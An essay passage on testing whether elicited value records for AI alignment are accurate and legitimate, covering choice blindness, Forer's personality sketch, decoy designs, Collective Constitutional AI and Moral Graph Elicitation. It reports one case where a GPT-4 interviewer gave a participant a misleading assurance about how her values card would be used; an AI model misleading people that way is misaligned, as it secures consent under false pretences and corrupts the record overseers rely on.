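All of these tests assume the choice is correct and use it to judge the record, but people often act against what they care about. A father can value patience and still shout at his children at bedtime. A method that recorded "patience" would fail to predict his behavior, but he would probably say that the record was accurate and that he had failed to live up to it.

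Chatbot ratings are a less dramatic example. In the PRISM data, longer replies got higher scores, and length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured. Few people would list length among their values. Some raters may have taken it as a sign of thoroughness, which they do value, and others may just have been impressed by the amount of text. If a tester treats ratings as the standard, a record of someone's values that leaves out length will score lower, even though that person might well approve of the omission.

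The usual reply is that a value has to make a difference somewhere. If the volunteer's belief in letting people choose for themselves never affected what she did, advised, regretted or admired in others, it would be hard to distinguish from a slogan. This is persuasive, but making a difference somewhere is a much weaker requirement than predicting every choice. The father's value shows when he apologises, and when he picks a calm babysitter over a strict one.

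A tester can therefore look for choices in which a value has a fair chance of showing, because people have time to think, know their options and face no strong temptation. If the volunteer picks a pushy reply that her card would have ruled out, the tester can also show her the choice a week later and ask whether she stands by it. Regret would count in favour of the card, while a good reason for the exception would suggest that the card is incomplete.

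Which later choices are relevant also depends on the developer's purpose. The card is meant to guide how a chatbot talks to a frightened stranger, so the volunteer's preferences among replies to other strangers are more relevant than how she treats her sister. Her treatment of her sister would matter more if the developer were building an assistant to act on the volunteer's behalf.

### Hypothetical and real choices

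Most of the choices in these studies were hypothetical. Nothing depended on how people answered the dilemmas, or on their judgments about stealing bread or about the imaginary patients in the kidney-allocation models. People may behave differently when their choices have consequences.

Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared imagined choices with real ones in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, which the participants could redirect to a single mouse by pressing a button. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Another group only imagined the situation. People who imagined the choice were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice.

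The first finding means a developer can't use a survey of imagined cases to tell what share of people would act a certain way. The second is harder to interpret because each participant made the real choice only once. A single yes-or-no decision is very noisy, and without a retest nobody can say how well any method could have predicted it.

The economic games that Park and colleagues ran are the other evidence with real stakes. Interviews predicted people's survey answers but not their choices about money. This may be because people describe themselves as more generous than they are, but the games also differed from the survey in subject, so the money may not be the reason. A researcher could test this by having the same people play each game twice, once for real money and once for hypothetical money, and checking whether the interviews predict the hypothetical choices better.

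## Showing people the result and asking if it is theirs

The father who shouts at bedtime could still agree with a record saying that he values patience. To test for endorsement, an interviewer shows the volunteer her card about abortion advice and asks whether it states what she values. This takes a minute, and she knows things about herself that no observer can see. But people also agree with descriptions that would fit anybody, and sometimes with the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier.

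### Evidence, or part of a good life

A developer might want the volunteer's agreement as evidence that the card is accurate. That evidence is fallible, because she can be wrong about her own values. Suppose the card lists status as one of her values, and she denies caring about it. If her friends, her choices and her questionnaire answers all suggest that she does care, the developer can reasonably conclude that the card is right.

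Endorsement may also be part of what makes something good for a person. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that nothing can improve someone's life unless that person endorses it as valuable, a claim philosophers call the endorsement constraint. For example, a man might think worship is pointless and go to church only because his family would otherwise disown him. Dworkin thought worship could not improve this man's life unless he came to value it. He rejected what he called the additive view, which holds that worship might improve the man's life anyway and would improve it further if he came to value it.

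If endorsement is only evidence, other evidence can outweigh the volunteer's rejection of the card. Under the endorsement constraint, a developer who builds an assistant to improve her life can't use that evidence to overrule her. Even if the card describes her motives perfectly, an assistant that helps her gain status isn't doing her any good if she is ashamed of wanting it.

### Values learned under pressure

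People can come to endorse what deprivation or pressure has taught them to want. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the more serious case of women who have never had schooling or property of their own and say they don't want any.

Suppose the volunteer grew up in a town where girls who defied their fathers lost their homes. Her card says that a girl should do what her parents think best, and she sincerely agrees with it. Her agreement is as good evidence of what she now values as anyone else's. But threats taught her to approve of obedience, so it seems wrong to conclude from her agreement that obedience is good for her, or that a chatbot should recommend it to other girls.

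One reply is that Dworkin made endorsement necessary but not sufficient for a good life. He can agree that obedience does the volunteer no good even though she endorses it, and still deny that anyone could improve her life by imposing independence on her. He also held that endorsement doesn't count if it was produced by means, such as threats, that weakened the person's ability to think the matter over.

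Discounting endorsements of adaptive values, which people hold because their options were limited, requires somebody to decide whose endorsements count, and the values developers dislike may be the ones that look adaptive to them. Everyone's circumstances shape their values, and a well-paid graduate's ambitions also fit the options she happened to have. Asking every participant the same questions would be fairer. Would they keep this value if nobody could punish them for dropping it? Would they want their daughters to learn it? What do they make of a card from someone who grew up as they did and came to disagree? If they still endorse their own card, a developer has little ground for overruling them. This check is limited, though, because an hour of questions can't give people experience of options they never had.

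### One personality sketch for 39 students

Approval is easy to get even without pressure. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes giving 39 students in his introductory psychology class a test that asked about their hobbies, reading, secret hopes and similar topics. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One was that the reader has a great deal of unused capacity, and another was that the reader sometimes doubts whether a decision was right.

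The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was 4.26, and only five students rated it below 4. They rated the test itself slightly higher, at 4.31.

The people who took the test were right that the statements described them, but wrong to conclude that the results were specific to them, because the statements are true of most people. People may approve a values card for the same reason. Hardly anyone would reject a card that lists honesty, kindness and letting people think for themselves as values, so a method that gave everybody that card would look very accurate.

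Students were somewhat more discriminating when they judged single statements. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 as true, but only 12 students accepted the statement that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, while 9 rejected it and 18 were unsure. Students who accepted more statements also tended to rate the sketch higher, but their ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. The harshest critic accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Testers should therefore ask about each line of a card separately and give little weight to remarks such as "the chatbot really understood me."

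How much approval proves depends on how often people approve of cards that are wrong:

odds that the card is accurate, given approval = prior odds × P(approve | accurate) / P(approve | inaccurate).

Suppose half of a method's cards are accurate, and people approve of 95% of the accurate ones and 80% of the inaccurate ones. An approved card then has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54% chance of being accurate, only slightly above the initial 50%. If people approved of only 20% of inaccurate cards, the chance would be 83%. In the first case, rejection is more informative than approval, since only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of rejected cards would be accurate. A developer who reports only that 95% of participants approved of their cards hasn't shown how often people approve of inaccurate ones.

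### Defending an answer one never gave

Forer's students approved of statements that were mostly true. Later experiments tested whether people notice when a record of their own choice is false.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time (13%). The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included those who said later that something had seemed wrong.

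Participants were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked quite different than swaps between similar ones. Independent raters also found explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

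The effect also occurs with moral questions, which people may care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants saw general principles. The others saw issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. As participants turned the pages, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three statements had been reversed, so a person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to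 have agreed that it should be allowed to.

| Statements | Noticed at the time | Reported afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original answer at least once.

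Not all of these people were indifferent. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice a reversal than others.

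Some of this has milder explanations. The experimenter read each answer back ("so you do agree that...") before asking for reasons, and it takes some confidence to tell a researcher that your own form is wrong. Someone might also suspect they had misread the statement, then find some merit in the reversed version, as one can in most contested positions. But a volunteer looking at her card is in the same situation, because she has to decide whether to object to an official-looking statement of her views.

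#### The same effect in AI feedback

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of work RLHF depends on. Fifty online annotators compared pairs of AI replies and then explained each choice on a separate page. For four of each person's comparisons, that page labeled the rejected reply as the one the annotator had selected. Annotators objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

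Some of them may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had raised no objection described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Forgetting probably also mattered more than in the park, because the texts were unfamiliar and the page didn't show the other reply for comparison. It is also unclear whether the annotators had much of a preference to begin with, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when coin flips would match 50%. Still, anyone who relies on endorsement has much the same problem whether people fail to notice an error or fail to mention it.

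Hall and colleagues considered using choice blindness to test whether an attitude is real, so that an opinion would not count if the person failed to notice it had been reversed. They were reluctant to accept this, since it would imply that about half of Swedes had no articulated attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. A safer conclusion is that if people miss half of all complete reversals, their failure to object to a slightly wrong card is very weak evidence that the card is right. The same doubt applies to the confirmation window in the kidney study, which participants hardly ever used to go back.

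### A stronger procedure

A better endorsement test makes it easy for the volunteer to reject her card and shows how often she would reject a wrong one. It combines free editing, decoys, blind comparison and a second viewing.

#### Free editing

The volunteer should be able to delete, reword or add anything before anyone asks for her approval. Her edits are more useful than a rating because they show what is wrong. But if she leaves a card unchanged, it may be accurate, or she may not have read it closely.

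To find out which, testers can borrow from the choice-blindness experiments and plant one false criterion in each card. Suppose participants remove 40% of the planted criteria and an average of 0.6 of the method's own criteria per card. If the method's errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, each card originally contained about 1.5 errors (0.6 / 0.4), and 0.9 remain after editing. Planting criteria that range from a slight exaggeration to a complete reversal would also show how large an error has to be before people object.

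Testers who do this must tell participants afterwards and correct the cards, because a planted criterion could become one of a participant's values. Wu points to earlier research in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions.

#### Decoys

The volunteer should also see cards that aren't hers. What she proves by preferring her own depends on the alternative.

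| Decoy | What a preference for her own card would show |
|---|---|
| A card stating the opposite of hers | she can tell her values from their reverse |
| A card made from random answers | the method picked up something that fits her |
| A card built from everyone's most common answers | her card says more than what most people would accept |
| A stranger's real card on the same question | her card says something particular to her |

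A card that says the opposite of the participant's own is easy to reject, especially if it sounds callous. A stranger's card is the hardest decoy to reject, because it is as well written as the participant's own and its author is probably just as decent.

Asking people to pick their real result over a decoy can reveal differences between methods that plain ratings don't. Psychologists showed 52 college students a real and a bogus summary of their personality. The students picked out the real one at better than chance if it came from a standard personality questionnaire, but not if it came from an astrological chart. Their accuracy ratings showed Forer's effect for both kinds of summary.

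#### Blind comparison

Neither the volunteer nor the person running the session should know which card is hers. The cards need to match in length and style, and testers should remove any facts that would identify her. If her card mentions a sister in nursing school, she will pick it whether or not it gets her values right.

Participants should rate every card before choosing one, because a forced choice can't show that someone likes all of the cards or none of them. If 30 people each choose among four cards at random, about seven or eight will pick their own. Thirteen or more will do so only about 2% of the time.

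#### A second viewing

Right after an interview, the volunteer still remembers her own phrases and may want to be polite or to finish quickly. A month later, she can read the card more as a stranger would. This second viewing matters most if real values are those a person would accept on reflection. If she changes her verdict, the tester should ask why, as with a changed answer on a retest.

She should rate the cards afresh and not try to recall her earlier ratings. Three weeks after his demonstration, Forer asked 32 of the students, who by then knew about the trick, to write down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Sixteen had given it a 5, but only eight remembered doing so.

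### The Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit

*AI and My Values* used several parts of this procedure in a study of 20 people. Its Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit is a set of displays that show people what a language model has inferred about them. Participants first chatted with "Day", a chatbot instructed to behave like a good friend, with no mention of values. They sent it an average of 159 messages over about 24 days. They also filled in a 57-item version of the PVQ, then examined the results in a long interview.

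#### A graph without a decoy

The first display was a graph of topics from the person's chats, arranged by area of life and coloured by how positively the person had spoken about each one. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the graph accurately represented their values, and the group's average rating for that statement was 3.95 out of 5.

This is the kind of plain approval Forer warned about. Nobody rated another person's graph, so we don't know how close to 3.95 a stranger's graph would have scored. A stranger's graph would also be a poor decoy, because participants would immediately recognise the boyfriends, jobs and recipes in their own. A graph can match the topics of a conversation without capturing the person's values. One participant noted that if she kept talking about her job, Day's impression of her would come only from her job.

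#### Four imitations, rated blind

The second display did have decoys. A language model answered five questions in the participant's place. Two were the same for everyone and asked what the wealthy owe society and whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom. The other three were ones the participant had said they would use to vet a new friend. For each question, participants saw four unlabelled answers in shuffled order and rated each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

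The answers came from four personas. One was based on the person's chats, one on their PVQ scores, and one on random PVQ scores. The fourth took the opposite of the views the chats suggested.

| Persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Own PVQ scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random PVQ scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
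| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The percentages are not success rates. They rescale the average rating so that 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100%:

(mean rating − 1) / 5.

The baseline is the random persona, which used no information about the participant, yet its answers scored 51%, about the middle of the scale. Some participants said they gave it middling ratings because it sounded nice or was general enough to fit any kind of value. The chats scored 26 points higher, which is 53% of the 49 points between the baseline and a perfect score. The questionnaire scored 22 points above the baseline, or 45%. With only 20 participants, the four-point difference between the chats and the questionnaire could easily be chance.

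People don't always rate their own words "very much like me", so a perfect score isn't a realistic ceiling. The participants had written answers to their personal questions before the interview. The researchers could have had the model reword those answers in the style of the others, then mixed them in for the participants to rate. Those ratings would have shown how high an accurate answer can score.

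The ratings also mix stance and style, which the researchers acknowledge they allowed. A participant could say an answer was "like me" because of either one. Style was the most common theme in the comments. The chat persona could imitate the way a person wrote, and it brought in personal details such as a fear of heights. It could also do well on personal questions that had little to do with values. When one participant's question was about personality types, the chat persona guessed a type and got a 6, while the persona based on her PVQ scores said it had never worked out its type and got a 3.

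A cleaner comparison is between the two personas built from PVQ scores, because neither was based on the person's chats. Only one used the participant's own scores, and that made a difference of 22 points. This is good evidence that people can recognise a stance that follows from their values, but it was the questionnaire that captured those values, not the chats. To isolate what the chats revealed about values, the researchers could have rewritten all the answers in one neutral voice.

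The floor might also be too low. Random scores can describe an odd person, such as one who values both obedience and excitement and cares little about friends. The participants were all in their twenties and many were students, so a persona built from another participant's chats might have scored well above 51%.

#### The questionnaire and the chart

For the last display, a language model filled in the PVQ on each person's behalf from the chats. It gave the same answer as the participant on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. Two people who answered a six-point scale at random would come within one point of each other 44% of the time, and shared values push the figure up further. On the value of thinking for oneself, the model was within a point 75% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.01, probably because most participants rated that value highly. Agreement was best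 for humility, with a kappa of 0.48. (The percentages for individual values fit a count of 21 people, one more than took part.)

Participants then compared charts of their values without knowing where each came from. Some pairings set a chart against its own inverse. In the final pairing, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the model's. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, and the true share could be anywhere from about half to 90%. The charts contained no prose, so style couldn't affect the choice as it had with the personas. But people may have recognised their own answers in the questionnaire chart. The five who preferred the model's chart had some good reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought she had kept to the middle of the scale out of cultural habit.

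Participants read the model's explanations only after making this choice, which was fortunate because the explanations were persuasive. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it. The topic had never come up in his chats, but when he read the explanation he began to agree with it. If he had read it before choosing, his approval would have counted in the model's favour.

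The researchers recruited a convenience sample through their personal and professional networks, and participants who knew them may have rated generously. That could have inflated the graph's score of 3.95, but it can't easily explain why participants rated some unlabelled personas so much higher than others. No participant viewed the results a second time, so we don't know whether the preferences would have lasted.

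### Testing value profiles without asking their owners

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses people's PVQ scores to change the advice a model gives. For each request, the system picks the two relevant values that matter most to the user and steers the reply toward them. The researchers tested it on 152 profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. A language model rated which values each reply expressed, and the researchers correlated its ratings with the profile. The average correlation rose from 0.13 with no personalisation to 0.37 when the prompt named the two values, and to 0.52 when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

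None of those 959 people saw the replies. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recruited participants to rate replies in two further studies. In one, 52 people rated how well the reasoning in a reply supported its advice. In the other, 51 people used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate how strongly replies expressed particular values. Naming two values in the prompt raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left the others about the same. Readers could therefore detect the intended values, though the change was slight. The result does not show whether people who hold those values would recognise them in the advice.

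Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately avoided that question. They argue that users confuse whether a reply reflects their values with other qualities of the reply. The persona ratings in *AI and My Values* support this, but a decoy would remove much of the problem. The researchers could show each participant two replies from the same system, one steered by her own profile and one by a stranger's, and ask which better reflects what she cares about. Across many participants, each profile would be used equally often as the participant's own and as the stranger's, so a general preference for well-written or cautious replies would cancel out. The 52 people who judged the reasoning had already filled in the PVQ, so the researchers had the profiles they needed for this test.

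Decoys are still rare in work on eliciting values for AI. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants to approve their own values cards but did not test whether they would also have approved a stranger's. Park and colleagues, and Su and colleagues, judged their interviews by what could be predicted from them. Adding decoys to a values-card interview would take little extra work, since each participant's card can serve as a decoy for the next participant.

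## Asking people whether the process was legitimate

A developer who trains one chatbot for everybody can't follow every card. If the volunteer's card calls for letting the girl make up her own mind, and another participant's card calls for sending her to her pastor, the chatbot will sometimes give advice that one of them would never have given. The other four tests can't show whether this outcome is acceptable, because they check a record against one person's values, and no single outcome will match everyone's. The volunteer may still accept it if she thinks the procedure was fair, as people accept the winner of an election they voted against.

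The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that the task of alignment is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on his proposal that the process for choosing principles should give no party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike some of the principles may then still be content with how the developer arrived at them.

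### Input and output legitimacy

Klingefjord and colleagues borrow a distinction from political theory between input and output legitimacy. A process has input legitimacy if participants believe it drew on the right group of people and counted their contributions properly. It has output legitimacy if its results compare well with those of other known processes, look like good compromises between the groups concerned, and can be checked. If a panel of judges wrote excellent rules for a chatbot without consulting anyone, the rules might have output legitimacy but not input legitimacy.

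People's beliefs about a process can be wrong. Suppose a company consults a thousand people, throws their answers away and publishes rules that its staff wrote beforehand. Participants who never find out may call the process fair. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) mentions two ideas of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, legitimacy is a prestige that people grant to those in authority. On the other idea, a policy is legitimate when the people under it have good reason to support it. The company could have legitimacy in the first sense even though its rules lack it in the second. Ratings measure only whether people give their support. Whether they have good reason to depends on facts about the process, such as who took part and who made the final decision.

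OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, a call for grant proposals, lists several problems that can undermine a democratic process. They include failing to represent some groups, manipulation by special interests, poorly informed participants and "participation washing", or staging a consultation that has little influence. A participant who is satisfied with the process might not notice any of these problems.

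### Voting on a chatbot's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies against a written list of principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write such a list. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but screened out anyone who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators removed duplicates and any that were offensive, unclear or beyond what a list of principles could change, which left 275.

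To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the score for a statement s was

P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

The effective cut-off was 0.723. If 99% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59 and fails, however large the first group is. A minority spread across both groups doesn't get this protection. If 10% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else agrees, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) accordingly describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

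Huang, Liao and colleagues report no ratings of whether participants thought the process was fair. The website had an optional feedback form, and nobody used it to report a bad experience, but that is weak evidence of approval. The researchers argue that the low level of disagreement makes it less likely that some group will reject the principles as unrepresentative. But they infer this from how people voted on statements, and someone can agree that an AI should be respectful and still object to the cut-off or to researchers deciding which statements were relevant.

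The participants didn't judge the resulting model either. Hired raters compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own list and found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. On a benchmark built from opinion polls, the model trained on the public's principles matched the views of every political group 2 to 3 points less well than the other model. This is probably because it declined more often to give political opinions, since many of the public's principles were about being impartial. The public may be glad to have a chatbot that avoids giving political opinions, but finding out would require asking them.

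### How Moral Graph Elicitation works

Klingefjord and colleagues thought that principles chosen in this way were too vague to guide a model. One of them told it to pick the response with "the most good qualities". They set six criteria for what they call an alignment target, the data that a developer turns into an objective for training:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained | specific guidance for specific situations |
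| Generalizable | values that carry over to situations nobody asked about |
| Scalable | wiser values as more people take part |
| Robust | resistance to outsiders with money or persuasive slogans |
| Legitimate | recognition and endorsement by the people the model affects |
| Auditable | a visible route from what participants said to what the model does |

Moral Graph Elicitation is their attempt to meet all six. Each participant starts by choosing one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. Besides the one about abortion, the choices are a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used on January 6th.

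GPT-4 then conducts the interview. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects, when she last lived by it, or whom she admires for living by it. It also asks what she, or the person she admires, paid attention to at the time. It writes the values card from her answers, and she can edit it. In the trial, 97% of participants got far enough to receive a card.

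Before showing a participant her card, the system looks for an existing card that expresses the same value and, if it finds one, shows her that instead. The 500 people in the trial ended up with 85 distinct cards, so most of them must have accepted wording from somebody else's interview. When asked afterwards, 95% said the shared card represented them well. GPT-4 may have matched them accurately, or they may have accepted a description that would fit almost anyone, as Forer's students did when they recognised themselves in a generic personality sketch.

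GPT-4 next looks for pairs of cards in which one could be a wiser version of the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from the first to the second. In one story, a parent wants the chatbot to instil discipline, works out that discipline was meant to give the child a sense of achievement, and decides that curiosity is a better way to do that. Each participant reads three stories on themes close to her own card, and says whether the person in each became wiser ("yes", "no" or "not sure"). When a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies, such as advising someone in distress. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

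To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of a value v is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u),

where N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows that leave u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and helping the child with projects of his own wiser than curiosity. Curiosity and projects each have one arrow pointing to them, so a simple count would call it a tie. PageRank scores the three values in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.57, because the value that beat curiosity also inherits credit for curiosity's win over discipline. This assumes that people who accept both steps would also prefer projects to discipline directly.

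Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgments were added, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but only 22% of the 60 conversations produced that value. The others produced 19 different ones, so the rise of one value is weak evidence of how the graph treated these women's views as a whole.

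### What 500 Americans rated

The 500 participants resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's final position in the graph was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. With a sample of 500, the two figures near 89% should be accurate to within about 3 points, so sampling error is a smaller problem than working out what people were agreeing to.

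#### Feeling represented

The researchers seem to have measured representation by asking whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. That question is closer to endorsement than to input legitimacy, since it leaves out who else took part and how the votes were counted. Still, the answers show that people whose first reply sounded like a political slogan felt as well represented as everyone else, although they could have resented a chatbot that kept asking what lay behind the slogan.

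One interview shows how someone can approve a card because they misunderstand how it will be used. A Christian participant first said that abortion is murder. The chatbot went on to write a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved of it for Christians, but said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She objected again, and it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

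Its assurance was misleading, because the graph is meant to shape one model for everybody, and the card she approved applies to "the user", whatever the user's religion. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to the considerations behind it. But if she later said she felt well represented, her answer would have counted towards the 89.1% even though she had misunderstood what she was contributing to.

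#### Accepting a position in the graph

For the question about fairness, participants saw their own value beside two neighbouring values, one that other people had judged wiser and one judged less wise. This softens a low ranking, because a participant sees a value below hers and doesn't see how far hers is from the top.

An appendix describes the 89% differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which would be a much stronger result. A participant can think her value's position is fair, given the votes, and still believe the voters were wrong, but if she ranks the winner above her own value, she has changed her mind. The main text's description is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim.

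#### The comparison with Polis

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two consultations on Polis with 300 Americans each. One replicated Collective Constitutional AI, and the other used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation got higher ratings on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy.

The second consultation makes the comparison more useful because it rules out the possibility that people found abortion a more engaging topic than general rules for chatbots. But the two methods differ in almost every other way. One group had a personal conversation with an interviewer who asked about their lives, and the other clicked through statements by strangers. The higher ratings could come from the values cards, the stories, the graph or the interviewer's attention.

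#### Moving values between scenarios

The trial also tested whether values carry over to new situations. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers count this as evidence that the values generalize, since people would otherwise have picked only cards from their own scenario.

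The numbers would be the same if the cards were too general to fit one scenario better than another. They also count somewhat against the claim that the graph is fine-grained, because a card written about the January 6th weapons should be less useful to a girl considering an abortion than a card written for her. Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't approving everything, but their choices didn't depend on which scenario a card came from.

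The way the system chose the cards may explain part of this. The system started from popular and recent cards and showed each participant the six closest in meaning to her own. Cards from other scenarios therefore appeared only if they resembled something she had said. A better test would add cards that should not fit the abortion question, such as one about describing technical equipment precisely, and check that people reject them.

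#### Votes on stories that GPT-4 wrote

The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They had instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a majority vote for curiosity over discipline may reflect how well the story was told. They could test this by having GPT-4 also write the reverse story, in which a parent who prized curiosity learns that a child without discipline never finishes anything, and showing it to other participants. If majorities approve of both changes, the arrow from discipline to curiosity is little evidence that people consider curiosity the wiser value.

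The graph contained only one small loop, in which a chain of "wiser" judgments led back to where it started. But if GPT-4 mostly proposed changes in one direction, this coherence may come more from GPT-4 than from the participants.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only some kinds of legitimacy. They didn't ask whether participants thought the right group had been consulted, and for output legitimacy they collected opinions only about the graph. Full output legitimacy would also depend on what people think of a model trained on the graph and of that model's effects on society, but the researchers had not yet finished training one. There was also no retest, so we don't know whether participants would still have called the result fair a month later.

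### Fairness in an algorithm for donated food

Lee and colleagues asked about fairness in long interviews rather than with rating scales. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. The staff wanted an algorithm to suggest where each donation should go. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods would get less.

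Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations all took part. Each participant trained a model of their own judgment by choosing between pairs of possible recipients, much as in the kidney studies, or could write a scoring rule instead. For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible recipients. If there are m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points, and the algorithm adds up the points. Participants also helped decide how much each group's models should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. An employee makes the final choice from the highest-scoring recipients.

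Participants said that including several groups made both the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. The interviews also uncovered reasons that a rating would have missed. One volunteer called the algorithm fair because everyone had built it together, but trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty. A single question about "the process" would have mixed these two judgments. A donor found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, so he might have judged the same algorithm differently if it had come from a stranger. Another participant accepted the voting method because he couldn't think of an alternative.

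The study was small, and only 15 of the 23 people who started completed all the sessions. The final interviews therefore missed eight people, although the algorithm still counted their models' votes. The people who eat the food weren't among the participants. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations spoke for their interests. Those are practical reasons, but a high fairness rating from everyone else can't establish whether clients would consider the process fair.

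The researchers also tested what the algorithm would have done with 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate of the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This gives participants something to check. A volunteer who worries about poverty can see that more food would have gone to poor areas and that drivers would have travelled slightly less. The results come from a simulation on old records, so they don't show whether volunteers would have agreed to make all those trips.

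### OpenAI's consultations

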